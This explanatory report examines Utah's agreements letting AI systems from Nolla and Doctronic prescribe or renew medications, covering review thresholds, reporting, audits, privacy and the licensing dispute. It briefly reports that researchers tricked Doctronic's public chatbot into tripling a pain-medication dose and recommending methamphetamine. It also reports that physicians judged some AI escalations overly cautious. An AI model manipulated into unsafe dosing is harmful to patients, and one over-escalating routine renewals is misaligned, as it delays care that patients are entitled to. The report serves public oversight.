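Legion's targets are much harder to reach. Physicians can disagree with its AI on no more than 4 of the first 250 requests and 9 of the next 1,000. Nolla is allowed up to 5 disagreements in its first 100 cases, and another 25 in the next 500 if the same target applies to them. A system with a true agreement rate of 95 percent would pass Nolla's first test more often than not, but would have less than a 1 percent chance of passing Legion's.

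There are reasons for Nolla's lower percentage, even though the Office says that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than continuing one. A renewal is mostly a yes-or-no decision about a drug that another clinician has already chosen, so physicians should agree more often. Nolla's AI has to choose among eight treatments, and several may be reasonable. An error with an antidepressant can also do more damage than an error with a cream. Nolla's terms include a second physician and an explicit requirement to miss no hard stops, neither of which appears in the published summary of Legion's terms.

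These reasons justify a lower target percentage but not a smaller number of patients. If physicians are more likely to disagree about acne, the state needs more cases to tell reasonable disagreement from error. The reasons also do not explain why Nolla's target stays at 95 percent in the second stage, when the AI's choices reach patients before a physician reviews them. Legion's target is higher at that stage than under full review.

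Nolla's terms are clearer than those Doctronic signed in October 2025. Doctronic's Schedule B listed what the company would measure in each phase, including concordance, but set no minimum it had to reach. Some measures concerned service quality more than safety, such as renewal speed and customer satisfaction in the third phase.

### How Doctronic's threshold changed after signing

The state and Doctronic later changed the rule for leaving the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Each group of drugs now advances separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions within that group, and the Office must still approve the move. (The signed contract counted patients, not prescriptions, but the two numbers would have been similar at the start.)

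The new rule is much stricter. Doctronic's list contained about 190 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would have averaged little more than one per drug. If most had been for common blood pressure pills, the AI could have started renewing blood thinners on its own after physicians had checked very few blood thinner prescriptions. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular, metabolic and mental health. If the groups correspond to these classes, physicians must review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the AI can renew everything without prior approval. Rarer groups, such as eye medicines, may take much longer than common ones.

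It is unclear when the change took effect. Fortune (2026) and Axios reported in January that the threshold of 250 applied to each group, although the contract signed in October set a single total. The parties may have agreed on the stricter version before launch and amended the text afterwards, in which case anyone relying on the signed contract in the meantime would have had the wrong threshold.

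Doctronic stayed in its first phase for months. A physician was still reviewing every refill in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). In mid-July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors still reviewed all refill orders and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. The state evidently required more than the passage of time before letting Doctronic advance. But slow demand could also explain the delay, since Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the first five months' results as based on a small sample.

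The state also removed butalbital and flecainide from Doctronic's list. Butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, can cause dependence, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, can trigger dangerous heart rhythms. The state's slides listed other improvements to the pilot, including stronger requirements for medical records and continuity of care, and user terms that made liability clearer.

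If the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy decided that 100 patients were too few and wanted to change the number in Schedule B, Nolla could refuse to sign the change under its contract. The Office would still have the stronger position, because it could withhold its written approval for the second stage until it had seen more cases, or end the agreement. Doctronic's contract was unclear about who had to agree to such changes. One clause let the Office's director amend the proposal in writing after consulting the Division, but another required both parties to sign any modification.

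## What Nolla must report and disclose, and how the state checks it

Nolla supplies most of the evidence the state will use to decide whether physicians may review fewer prescriptions. The company counts its own disagreements, complaints and missed hard stops, and the physicians who judge the cases may work for Nolla. The usefulness of its reports therefore depends on how much detail they must contain and how outsiders check them.

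### Reports and their deadlines

Section 6(H) of the contract between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla covers reporting. A neighbouring clause refers to "mandatory reporting, statistical validation, and evaluation requirements" under Sections 6(H) and 20(E). The phrase "statistical validation" suggests that Nolla must provide both its own summaries and the data someone else would need to recalculate its results.

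The Office also describes the schedule in its public answers, which explain what care pathway pilots submit, and in its guide for healthcare applicants, which sets out what the Office expects of health pilots in general. Neither document binds Nolla unless the contract contains the same duty, but Nolla would be unwise to ignore either because it needs the Office's written approval to advance.

| Deadline | What the company submits | Where the duty appears |
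|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | Notice of a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event | Public answers on care pathway pilots |
| Monthly | Safety summary | Public answers on care pathway pilots |
| Monthly | Data on performance, safety and adverse events, followed by a meeting | Guide for all health pilots |
| Quarterly | Operational report | Public answers on care pathway pilots |
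| Quarterly | Extra data, trends and lessons, plus a report for the public | Guide for all health pilots |
| End of the eleventh month | Annual report | Guide for all health pilots |
| Within 30 days after the agreement ends | Closing report on harm, lawsuits and complaints | Doctronic's contract |

The 24-hour reports also return the pilot to full physician review. But Nolla can report only what it knows. If a patient went to hospital on a Saturday and mentioned it at a check-in the following Thursday, the state would hear about it at least five days after the visit. The 24-hour rule is still an improvement on Doctronic's contract, which requires the company to report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware" but sets no deadline in hours.

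According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the monthly and quarterly reports track how often physicians agree with the AI, how often the AI escalates a case, what users complain about, and when hard stops apply. A hard-stop log can show how many pregnant applicants the AI turned away, but someone would have to recheck the accepted patients to find any it missed.

Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives a better idea of the detail the state can demand. Each month Doctronic must report how many requests its AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and the agreement rate for each group. It must also send its physicians' observations and redacted excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases.

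Nolla should also report physicians' agreement with the AI's refusals separately from their agreement with its prescriptions. Suppose the AI turned away 500 applicants and prescribed for another 500. If physicians agreed with 99 percent of the refusals but only 92 percent of the prescriptions, the combined rate would be 95.5 percent. Nolla could appear to meet its 95 percent target even though physicians had objected to 40 prescriptions.

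According to the guide from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the annual report covers the pilot's overall safety, lessons learned and any measured public health benefits, such as better access to care or fewer emergency visits. If Nolla's year began on October 5, 2026, the report would be due in early September 2027, at about the same time as any extension request. The Office would have roughly a month to read the report before deciding on the extension.

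The state can also agree to collect less data. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy wrote in a status note on its web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it and the company had adjusted the scope of data collection "by mutual agreement". They put core safety measures first and left economic and public health outcomes for later. That order was sensible, but the change weakens the Office's assurance that anyone can read a published agreement and see what a company must report, because Doctronic's contract would have led a reader to expect more than the Office was receiving.

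### What patients learn before they use the AI

Utah law already requires a business to disclose when someone is dealing with AI in a regulated occupation such as medicine. Doctronic's contract goes further and requires the company to tell patients four things before its AI deals with their request:

- the company's name and contact details
- that they are interacting with generative AI
- exactly how the company will use and share their information, including their conversations with the AI
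- that they can complain to the Office, with a phone number or web address for doing so

Patients must acknowledge this notice before they can use the service. Nolla's notice is probably similar.

Doctronic's list leaves out whether a physician will check the prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. This matters more for Nolla because the answer changes during the pilot. Patients in the first and third stages could receive the same notice that they are dealing with AI. Nolla could fix this by adding one sentence about physician review and updating it at each stage.

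### Where to complain

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks people with concerns about a pilot to email the office, and says that patients' experiences inform its audits. It directs complaints about a licensed practitioner's conduct to the Division, and complaints about deceptive business practices to the state's Division of Consumer Protection.

A patient may not know where to send a complaint. Someone who developed a severe rash would probably write to the Office if the AI had chosen the cream, but to the Division if one of Nolla's clinicians had ignored messages about the rash. If Nolla had also charged more than it advertised, that part of the complaint would go to consumer protection. Complaints sent only to Nolla may still reach the state, since the company's reports must cover user complaints, but what the state learns would depend on how Nolla classifies and summarises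 them.

### Selling, sharing and advertising

The ban on selling or sharing user data in Section 6(E) of Nolla's contract extends to personal health information and "derived metadata", which would presumably include a severity score that the AI had calculated from a face scan. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla agreed on five exceptions:

- cloud, hosting and technical companies that work strictly on Nolla's behalf
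- pharmacists, pharmacies and treating clinicians who need the data to provide care
- the Office, the Division and outside auditors vetted by the Office
- disclosures that a law, court order or administrative subpoena requires
- anyone the patient chooses, with the patient's explicit consent or direct instruction

A patient could use the last exception to send the scans to their own dermatologist, but a skincare brand could not buy a list of patients with oily skin.

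Nolla may still show patients advertisements, but it must label them clearly and disclose any sponsorship or business relationship behind a recommendation. A brand could pay Nolla to promote a moisturiser in the app, as long as Nolla disclosed the deal and did not share patients' data. Labels help, but patients may still struggle to tell a paid suggestion from medical advice when both come from the app that chose their prescription.

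Doctronic's terms are stricter. They forbid the company to use patients' information for advertising or other commercial purposes, even after removing identifying details. Section 6(E) of Nolla's contract restricts transfers of data but contains no general ban on Nolla's own commercial use. Unless Schedule B or another clause prevents it, Nolla could use a patient's severity score to decide which of its own products to advertise. It could probably also use the scans to improve its AI, which might benefit later patients, but current patients should know about this use.

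### Audits and outside reviewers

The Utah Code requires the Office to conduct regular audits but does not set their frequency. Participants submit reports for these audits, so an audit may begin with the company's own figures. The Office says it verifies the key figures, starting with safety, but its public answers do not explain how.

Reading a monthly report would be a weak audit. A stronger one would draw 50 patients at random from Nolla's records, compare their answers and prescriptions with the hard-stop rules, and ask some of them whether they had side effects that never appeared in a report. The Office may have limited time for this. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the Medical Licensing Board, the Office asked for help evaluating about 40 new pilot proposals.

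According to the Office, independent technical firms and academic health organisations review de-identified decision logs from care pathway pilots and stress-test the guardrails. Nolla's contract requires the company to remove identifying details from individual records it shares for outside validation.

De-identification protects patients but makes it harder to check the AI's diagnoses. Federal health privacy rules list full-face photographs among the details that identify a person, and Nolla's AI bases its diagnosis on scans of the whole face. An auditor with only the written log could confirm that the AI had refused everyone who reported a pregnancy, but could not tell whether it had mistaken rosacea for acne. Nolla could supply cropped images of the affected skin, but these would hide the overall pattern on the face, which often helps a dermatologist distinguish the two conditions.

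Doctronic's pilot shows that outside testing can find problems that routine reports miss. A third-party red-teaming report identified potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse by users. The Office concluded that the guardrails substantially limited the risk to typical users. It also began an independent evaluation of Doctronic and added outside validation of the company's reported data, but no results from either appear to be public as of early December 2026.

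### The yearly report to the Legislature

Before November 30 each year, the Office must report to the Business and Labor Interim Committee, a group of legislators who study business and labor issues between sessions. The Act requires the report to cover the programme's proposed research agenda, its findings and outcomes, the agreements signed, and any legislation the Office recommends.

The 2026 report is the first that could mention Nolla, but no copy appears to be publicly available as of early December. It could include little about Nolla's performance, because a pilot that began on October 5 would have run for eight weeks by the deadline and produced perhaps one monthly summary.

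Judging by an earlier example, these reports can be brief. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) lists activities such as hiring staff, surveying licensed professionals and choosing a research agenda. The Office signed its first agreement only in December 2024, so it probably had no pilot results to present.

Legislators will consider the clinical AI draft, and whether to renew the programme, in a session that starts in January 2027. But the next yearly report is not due until November 2027, after Nolla's first year should have ended. Unless legislators ask for Nolla's monthly figures, they will have to rely mainly on what the state learned from Doctronic.

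### What the public can see

The Office publishes the signed agreements, redacted proposals, and a list of pilots with each one's signing date, term and legal relief. Meetings of the Medical Licensing Board are open, and their minutes are public. An outsider can learn from these sources what a company promised, but not how well it is doing.

The public quarterly reports are meant to fill that gap. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that an analysis in the journal JAMA Health Forum in March 2026 had highlighted the need for independent evaluation and public performance reporting. The guide from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects each public report or announcement to disclose at least:

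- the current phase of the pilot
- the dates on which it changed phase, and the results that justified each change
- how often reviewers disagreed with the AI, compared with how often they disagreed with each other
- a general description of the cases in which they disagreed with the AI

This minimum list does not include the number of patients, adverse events, complaints or missed hard stops. Nolla could meet this requirement without revealing whether a 95 percent agreement rate came from 100 cases or 1,000, or whether any patient had been hurt. Its first quarterly report would not be due before January 2027, so Nolla is not in breach for having none in early December.

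Anyone can request more information under Utah's Government Records Access and Management Act. In principle, the public can obtain the monthly reports this way, although a company can ask the state to protect business secrets. Under Doctronic's contract, some records may become public, but the state will classify the company's application as protected.

### What Doctronic's reporting produced

Doctronic has been running for longer than Nolla, and three sets of information about its results have reached the public.

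| Period | How the information became public | Main figures |
|---|---|---|
| About the first three months | Status note from the Office | Two monthly reports received, no serious safety incidents reported |
| First five months | State data sheet, published in May 2026 | AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those, or 97% after a second review |
| January to September 2026 | Journalists obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state | 2,317 requests, fewer than 600 completed by the AI |

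The status note acknowledged that the Office had no robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about multilingual support, round-the-clock availability and convenience for some pharmacists. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its clinicians and its AI disagreed and rated none as worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". The company assigned those ratings itself, although it used a published scale.

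The five-month results also covered the cases the AI did not recommend for renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians thought 69 percent of the AI's escalations were appropriate and the other 31 percent overly cautious. The AI escalated 28 percent of all cases, so physicians thought it was overly cautious in about 9 percent of the total. The Office wrote that it was not "rushing" to see overcaution reduced. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

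The remaining disagreements were mostly requests for more information, such as a recent laboratory result. In about two thirds of those cases, a second physician thought the renewal was already appropriate. Physicians at Doctronic reviewed the cases, so these figures are encouraging but do not independently confirm that the AI was right.

In the September data, the AI completed at most about 26 percent of the requests, far below the 72 percent it recommended for renewal in the earlier results. At 72 percent, it would have completed almost 1,700. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) credits the Utah Investigative Journalism Project with obtaining the data and the radio station KUER with publishing them on October 22.

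The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because the 72 percent may cover only requests that reached a decision by the AI. Other patients may have given up, failed the identity check, or asked for a drug that was not on the list. But the difference shows that a percentage can mislead when readers don't know which cases it leaves out. A useful public report from Nolla would give separate counts of the people who started the questionnaire, were turned away, reached a clinician, and received a prescription.

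The count also limits what Doctronic's safety record can show. The company has publicly claimed 97 percent agreement and no adverse events, and Nonalgorithmic notes that both figures are the company's own. Even if 600 renewals had caused no harm, the true rate of adverse events could plausibly be as high as one in 200. Physicians also approved every renewal for at least the first half of the year, so the record is weak evidence of how safe the AI would be alone.

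Each of Doctronic's drug groups needs 250 renewals before it can advance, so fewer than 600 completed renewals could have brought at most two groups to that threshold. This assumes the state counts the same renewals towards it. Low use may therefore explain Doctronic's long stay in the first phase better than any safety problem does.

### Whether Doctronic's agreement continued

The parties finished signing Doctronic's contract on October 24, 2025, so its first term ended a year later. In late October 2026, the Office still said in its public answers that it had to decide on any continuation, and it did not say whether it had.

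The pilot probably continued. On November 19, Nonalgorithmic still said Utah patients could renew prescriptions through Doctronic for $4. That evidence is indirect, and neither the Office nor the company appears to have announced an extension. If there was no extension, the Division's promise not to enforce the licensing rules lapsed in October, and any renewal the AI has authorised since then falls under the ordinary law.

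Whether the agreement was extended also affects what the public learns next. If it had ended on October 24, Doctronic would have owed the state a closing report by November 23 on any lawsuits, complaints and harm to users. An extension postpones that report, possibly until late 2027.

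## The dispute over using agreements in place of medical licensing

Most of the public argument about Utah's agreements took place before Nolla's pilot began and concerned Doctronic's renewals. Critics objected both to the AI and to the way the state had authorised it. Some of their objections apply more strongly to Nolla's initial prescriptions than to renewals. Others depend on the risks of long-term medicines and hardly apply to acne creams.

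### The Medical Licensing Board's letter

Eight physicians and three physician assistants on the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed the letter that the Board sent the Office on April 20, 2026; the other three members did not. The signatories recommended that the state suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately, "pending further discussion". They did not oppose AI in principle and said they supported the Legislature's wish to explore it.

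They argued on medical grounds that every refill is a clinical decision, because a clinician has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or new drug interactions have appeared, and whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep refilling without this assessment might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The signatories also complained that the Board, which exists to protect the public, learned of the pilot only once patients could already use it. They dated the agreement to January 2026, the month of the announcement, but the parties had signed it in October, so the state had more than a month before the launch to tell the Board. The signatories added that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to review such proposals, but did not say whose motives they meant.

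A little over a month before the letter, security researchers announced that they had tricked Doctronic's chatbot into tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The researchers used the public chatbot, and Utah's refill system has some separate safeguards, so they did not show that a patient could get such a prescription through the pilot.

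### The state's refusal

Mark Steinagel, the Division's director, and Zach Boyd, the Office's director, replied the next day in a letter published by the Utah Department of Commerce that they would not suspend the pilot. Their main reason was that physicians still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so patients were already receiving care at the normal standard. They reminded the Board that it served "in an advisory capacity". They also wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the final version included many of their suggestions. They said neither the state nor the department had any interest in a company's financial success.

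In a footnote, the two directors questioned whether the Board could send such a letter. Utah's Open and Public Meetings Act requires public bodies to deliberate and act openly, and the directors maintained that the Board could make such a recommendation only in a public meeting. If they were right, the letter was the opinion of 11 members, not a formal act of the Board. That would not weaken its medical arguments, which the directors also answered.

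Full physician review was a good reason not to suspend the pilot immediately, because stopping it that week would have prevented little harm. It did not address the concern about later phases, when physicians see a refill only after it has gone out, or not at all. The directors also did not explain why the Office had consulted other doctors but not the Board. The law firm Hooper Lundy (2026) summarised the Board's position as a claim that it was best placed to judge whether a refill decision meets the standard of care. Steinagel and Boyd did not accept that claim, but they invited the Board to examine the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and suggest specialist reviewers.

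Doctronic carried on and told Fierce Healthcare that it remained focused on safely expanding access to routine care (*Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*).

### Support for the Board

On May 13 the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the call for a suspension. Its letter was mainly about renewals, but its first principle also covered diagnosis and "prescription initiation". Public Citizen argued that a licensed clinician who has meaningfully reviewed the patient's circumstances should make each of these decisions. Of the stages in Nolla's agreement, only the first could satisfy that principle.

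The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote to the Board in June with its Utah chapter. It asked the Board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed that they were safe, effective and equitable, but it did not repeat the demand for a suspension. It argued that high agreement between physicians and the AI would not be enough, because researchers should also examine whether the AI misses important problems or serves some groups of patients worse than others.

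Only one objection from a medical association seems to target Nolla's pilot. In the news summary that Responsibility2nd reposted, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, argued that such tools should not practise medicine autonomously. The summary does not include his reasons.

### What changed before Nolla's approval

By the time the state approved Nolla, the Board had its AI Working Group and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had a Clinical AI Advisory Network of local and national clinical leaders. The network's members assess whether a proposal is medically appropriate, what could harm patients and how good the evidence is. The Office now describes its exchange with the Board as "a feature of the arrangement rather than a problem", and says the Board is well placed to point out where oversight is thin.

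ASCO AI in Oncology, citing the company's press release, reported that practising physicians and dermatologists also reviewed Nolla's design before approval. Boyd called the pilot "a significant step forward" that kept rigorous oversight. But no Board member or independent dermatologist appears to have commented publicly on the pilot by early December 2026. Boyd's statement to KSL that Board members were included in the process therefore shows only that the state consulted them, and doesn't establish that they approved.

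Nolla's terms address some earlier criticism. In March, a Stanford Law School summary of *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), by the health law professor Michelle Mello, noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. Nolla's contract bans such disclaimers, and Nolla must meet a numerical target that Doctronic did not originally have. The state may have learned from its critics or from running the first pilot.

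### Whether the licensing rules are out of date

The Office's first argument for agreements is that lawmakers and agencies wrote most of the rules before this technology existed, so a rule can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm it was meant to prevent. The residency requirement is a fair example, since nobody designed it to keep out software.

However, licensing also serves to check a prescriber's competence before the public relies on it, and that purpose applies to software too. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) wrote that the state had given a machine an authority that previously required years of education, supervised training, testing and a licence. Some states have also responded to AI with laws that keep professional licences attached to humans, according to the law firm Quarles.

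The Office can reply that an agreement replaces the licence with other checks, including outside review, a short drug list and an initial period in which physicians approve every prescription. That is a reasonable substitute in Nolla's first stage, when licensed physicians still make the decision. After that stage, the state has to rely on its results much as it would rely on a physician's training and examinations.

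Utah also can't set aside a federal rule just because it considers the rule outdated. Sara Gerke, a law professor, co-wrote a paper on the Doctronic pilot in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with I. Glenn Cohen and Ravi B. Parikh. In the University of Illinois News Bureau interview *Autonomous AI-based drug prescribing rife with potential problems*, she said that federal law requires a practitioner "licensed by law" to authorise a refill, and that the phrase's plain meaning is a licensed human. She thought Utah's pilot might violate a law that the FDA had so far not enforced.

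Gerke raised the same question about first prescriptions when she commented on Nolla in October. The state's best answer is that a licensed physician's name is on every order. But it is unsettled whether a physician who approved only the protocol has authorised the individual prescription. The state's argument is weaker for Nolla than for Doctronic, because no doctor has already chosen the drug for the patient.

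### Whether the state needs a waiver to gather evidence

The Office says it makes these agreements mainly to find out whether and how a rule should change. But a company can gather much of the evidence for that without a waiver. Nolla already combined AI with clinicians' review in more than 40 states, so it could have compared the AI's proposals with the clinicians' decisions there and published the results.

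Several critics want that kind of evidence first. Mello's March paper called the pre-launch evidence on Doctronic's performance limited, and found no plans for independent evaluation or for publishing the company's own findings. The Office has since begun an independent evaluation of Doctronic. A pharmacy editorial on medical AI in general, *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, concluded that current evidence may support supervised use in selected settings but not autonomous prescribing.

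However, the state cannot learn from supervised use how often an AI's mistakes reach patients when nobody checks first, or whether those patients then ask for help. It can learn this only by allowing some prescriptions to go out before a physician has seen them.

This reply justifies the waiver mainly by Nolla's later stages, but in the third stage physicians will review as few as 10 percent of prescriptions. The Office could learn more from the second stage, when physicians still review every case. For example, it could randomly assign 250 patients to have their prescriptions approved before they go out and another 250 to have them reviewed afterwards. This trial would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in a side effect's rate from 10 to 19 percent, but it would probably miss a rise from 10 to 12 percent. Neither the Office nor Nolla has publicly mentioned such a comparison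 group.

### Whether the trial is narrow and low-risk

The low-risk argument is stronger for Nolla's eight topical treatments than for Doctronic's 190 or so drugs. ASCO AI in Oncology quotes Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, as saying people are right to worry about medical AI "that nobody can control", and that Nolla built its programme to be the opposite. The AI cannot improvise a treatment, so the trick that worked on Doctronic's public chatbot would be much less useful against it.

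The critics' main concerns about renewals carry over to Nolla unevenly:

| Concern about renewals | How it applies to Nolla's first prescriptions |
|---|---|
| The patient's health or other medicines may have changed since the last prescription | Less, because little of a cream enters the body, though a new pregnancy would matter at renewal |
| The patient may skip a visit at which a doctor would notice another problem | Sometimes, for example if a hormonal disorder is causing the acne |
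| Physicians' agreement with the AI does not prove that it is safe | More, because the AI and the physicians can share a mistaken diagnosis |
| Federal law may require a licensed human to authorise the drug | At least as much, because no doctor has chosen the drug before |

The risk may not stay low if each pilot becomes an argument for a more ambitious one. Gerke and her co-authors warned that the renewal programme could lead to autonomous first prescriptions, and Utah authorised Nolla within months. In March, Doctronic executive Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that prescriptions other than renewals could also be low-risk, giving strep throat as an example. Public Citizen feared that such systems would become normal before anyone had good evidence about them.

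The Office answers that each expansion needs a new agreement and that it requires more evidence for riskier uses. However, it approved Nolla before it had much evidence from the easier task of renewing prescriptions. Doctronic's AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals by September, and no independent evaluation of it was public. The Office could defend the decision by arguing that acne creams are safer than many of the drugs Doctronic's AI renews, but it couldn't say that renewals had already shown that the approach works.

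### Whether the pilot improves access to care

Even some critics accept that patients have trouble getting care. In the abstract of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Mello cites rural shortages of clinicians, cuts to insurance coverage and the unpaid work of answering renewal requests, and concludes that the renewal pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand". Gerke and her co-authors also granted that autonomous renewals might help in narrow clinical settings, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal and ethical?*

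The state's figures for Doctronic, however, have little bearing on acne. Medical Economics (2026) reports the state's estimate that renewals make up roughly 80 percent of all medication activity and that delays are a major cause of missed doses, but people with untreated acne are not missing doses of an existing prescription. Even for renewals, Gerke said that patients stop taking medicines for reasons such as cost and side effects, which automatic renewal alone cannot solve.

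Nolla makes a different argument, based on price and doctors' time. The summary reposted by Responsibility2nd compares Nolla's $4.99 monthly fee with $150 to $300 for a typical visit. Fadul told KSL that dermatologists freed from basic acne cases could spend more time on melanoma.

Both points are plausible, but patients already have alternatives to an office visit. Intermountain offers acne treatment in Utah through a pharmacist for $39 plus medication, and shops sell some effective acne products without a prescription. If most of Nolla's patients would otherwise have used one of these, the pilot would save them some money or time but reach few people who lacked care. Dermatologists would also gain little time if those patients had never planned to see one.

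Boyd told KSL that Nolla's monthly reports include patient numbers and outcomes. To measure access, the company would also need to ask new patients what treatment they had tried and what they would have done without the app. If a high share had gone untreated because of cost or distance, that would be good evidence for the pilot.

### An office that also promotes innovation

The Office lists its three objectives as "Observe and Learn, Protect the Public, and Foster Innovation". An agency that wants its programme to attract companies may be too generous when it negotiates with them, or too slow to end a pilot that is going badly. Public Citizen argued that the Office has expertise in technology policy but is not a medical licensing authority, and should defer to the Board on medical practice and patient safety.

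The state replies that it has no financial stake in any participant, that outside clinicians review proposals, and that the Division must agree before a pilot starts. Having no financial stake addresses the Board's remark about money, but officials can still want a programme to succeed without earning anything from it. The Division's veto is a better safeguard, even though the two agencies belong to the same department.

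Other regulators combine these aims too. The FDA approves medical products and also describes helping to speed up innovation as part of its mission.

The Board may also have a conflict of interest, because most of its members belong to professions whose work AI might replace. The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in 2015, after North Carolina's dental board tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. The Court held that a board controlled by practising members of the profession it regulates is not automatically exempt from competition law. The Utah Board's medical arguments still deserve consideration, but its possible conflict is a reason not to let it decide alone.

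### Terms negotiated with one company

A Utah agency must normally publish a proposed rule change and accept public comments. The Office and the Division instead negotiated an exception with Nolla, and the public could read the contract only afterwards. A dermatologist who thought 100 patients were too few for the first stage could formally say so only if the Office had asked for a review.

The state complained that the Board had acted outside a public meeting, although the state had itself negotiated Doctronic's agreement without telling the Board.

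The Office argues that an agreement leaves the general rule unchanged. The Legislature expressly authorised such agreements, and the Office has posted its draft on clinical AI for public comment. The Office can also correct the terms of a small pilot faster than an agency can amend a rule.

This is a good defence of a first experiment, but it weakens as similar agreements accumulate, because the Office is then making general policy one contract at a time. Utah already has several prescribing pilots with different thresholds for reducing physician review, and the Office has told the Board of about 40 new proposals. The Office could keep most of the flexibility by publishing minimum terms for all prescribing pilots, taking comments on them, and negotiating only the details with each company.

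### Patients in a test without research protections

Steinagel and Boyd called each agreement "a controlled test" in their letter to the Board. Before a medical study begins, an independent committee, known in the United States as an institutional review board, normally checks that the risks are reasonable and that participants understand they are joining research and what their alternatives are. The committee can also stop the study. Nolla's patients pay to take part in a test, but neither the state nor the company has said publicly that such a committee approved the pilot.

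The law may not require one. The main federal rules apply to research the federal government funds or conducts, and Nolla is a private company offering a service. The FDA has separate rules for clinical studies of products it regulates, which could apply if Nolla's software is a medical device and the pilot counts as a study of it. Whether the software is a device is unresolved, and the answer also affects how much protection patients receive.

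The Office does not discuss research rules in its public answers, but some of its safeguards serve similar purposes, such as outside clinical review and the return to full physician review after a severe adverse event. Nolla also says it obtains informed consent.

For a mild acne cream, these measures may protect patients from physical harm about as well as a research committee would. They are less adequate for consent, because a patient who agrees to treatment by an AI may not realise that the state is still finding out whether the AI can prescribe safely, or that pharmacist-led treatment is available. Nolla could explain both in a few sentences before asking for consent. The current arrangement also has no body that can stop the pilot but did not help set it up, and an independent committee would fill that role.

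### Licensing the AI instead

Bressman proposes instead that AI systems be licensed more like physicians. Experts would define the skills a clinical AI needs, test it before deployment and monitor it afterwards, under a central authority with common national standards. He compares Utah's approach to American medicine in the nineteenth century, when practitioners' training was very uneven. The Flexner Report of 1910 exposed wide differences between medical schools and spurred reforms that made training more uniform.

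National standards would reduce the risk that companies choose measures that suit their own products. The Office and the regulating agency approve every benchmark, but they negotiate the benchmarks separately with each company, so patients cannot use the results to compare Nolla with Legion Health.

No such licensing authority exists yet, and designing its test would be difficult. Bressman himself says that passing a board-style examination is no longer a useful measure, because an AI can answer the questions well and still behave unpredictably with real patients. The authority would have to observe the AI in supervised practice, as Nolla's physicians do in the first stage. Utah's pilots could help build the test if the companies all recorded diagnoses, missed hard stops and patients' outcomes in the same way.

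Congress would probably have to act as well. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would allow an AI to qualify as a prescriber under federal law if a state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. In April 2026 Bressman noted that the bill had not left committee. Even if the bill passed, Nolla would need FDA clearance or approval as well as Utah's authorisation.
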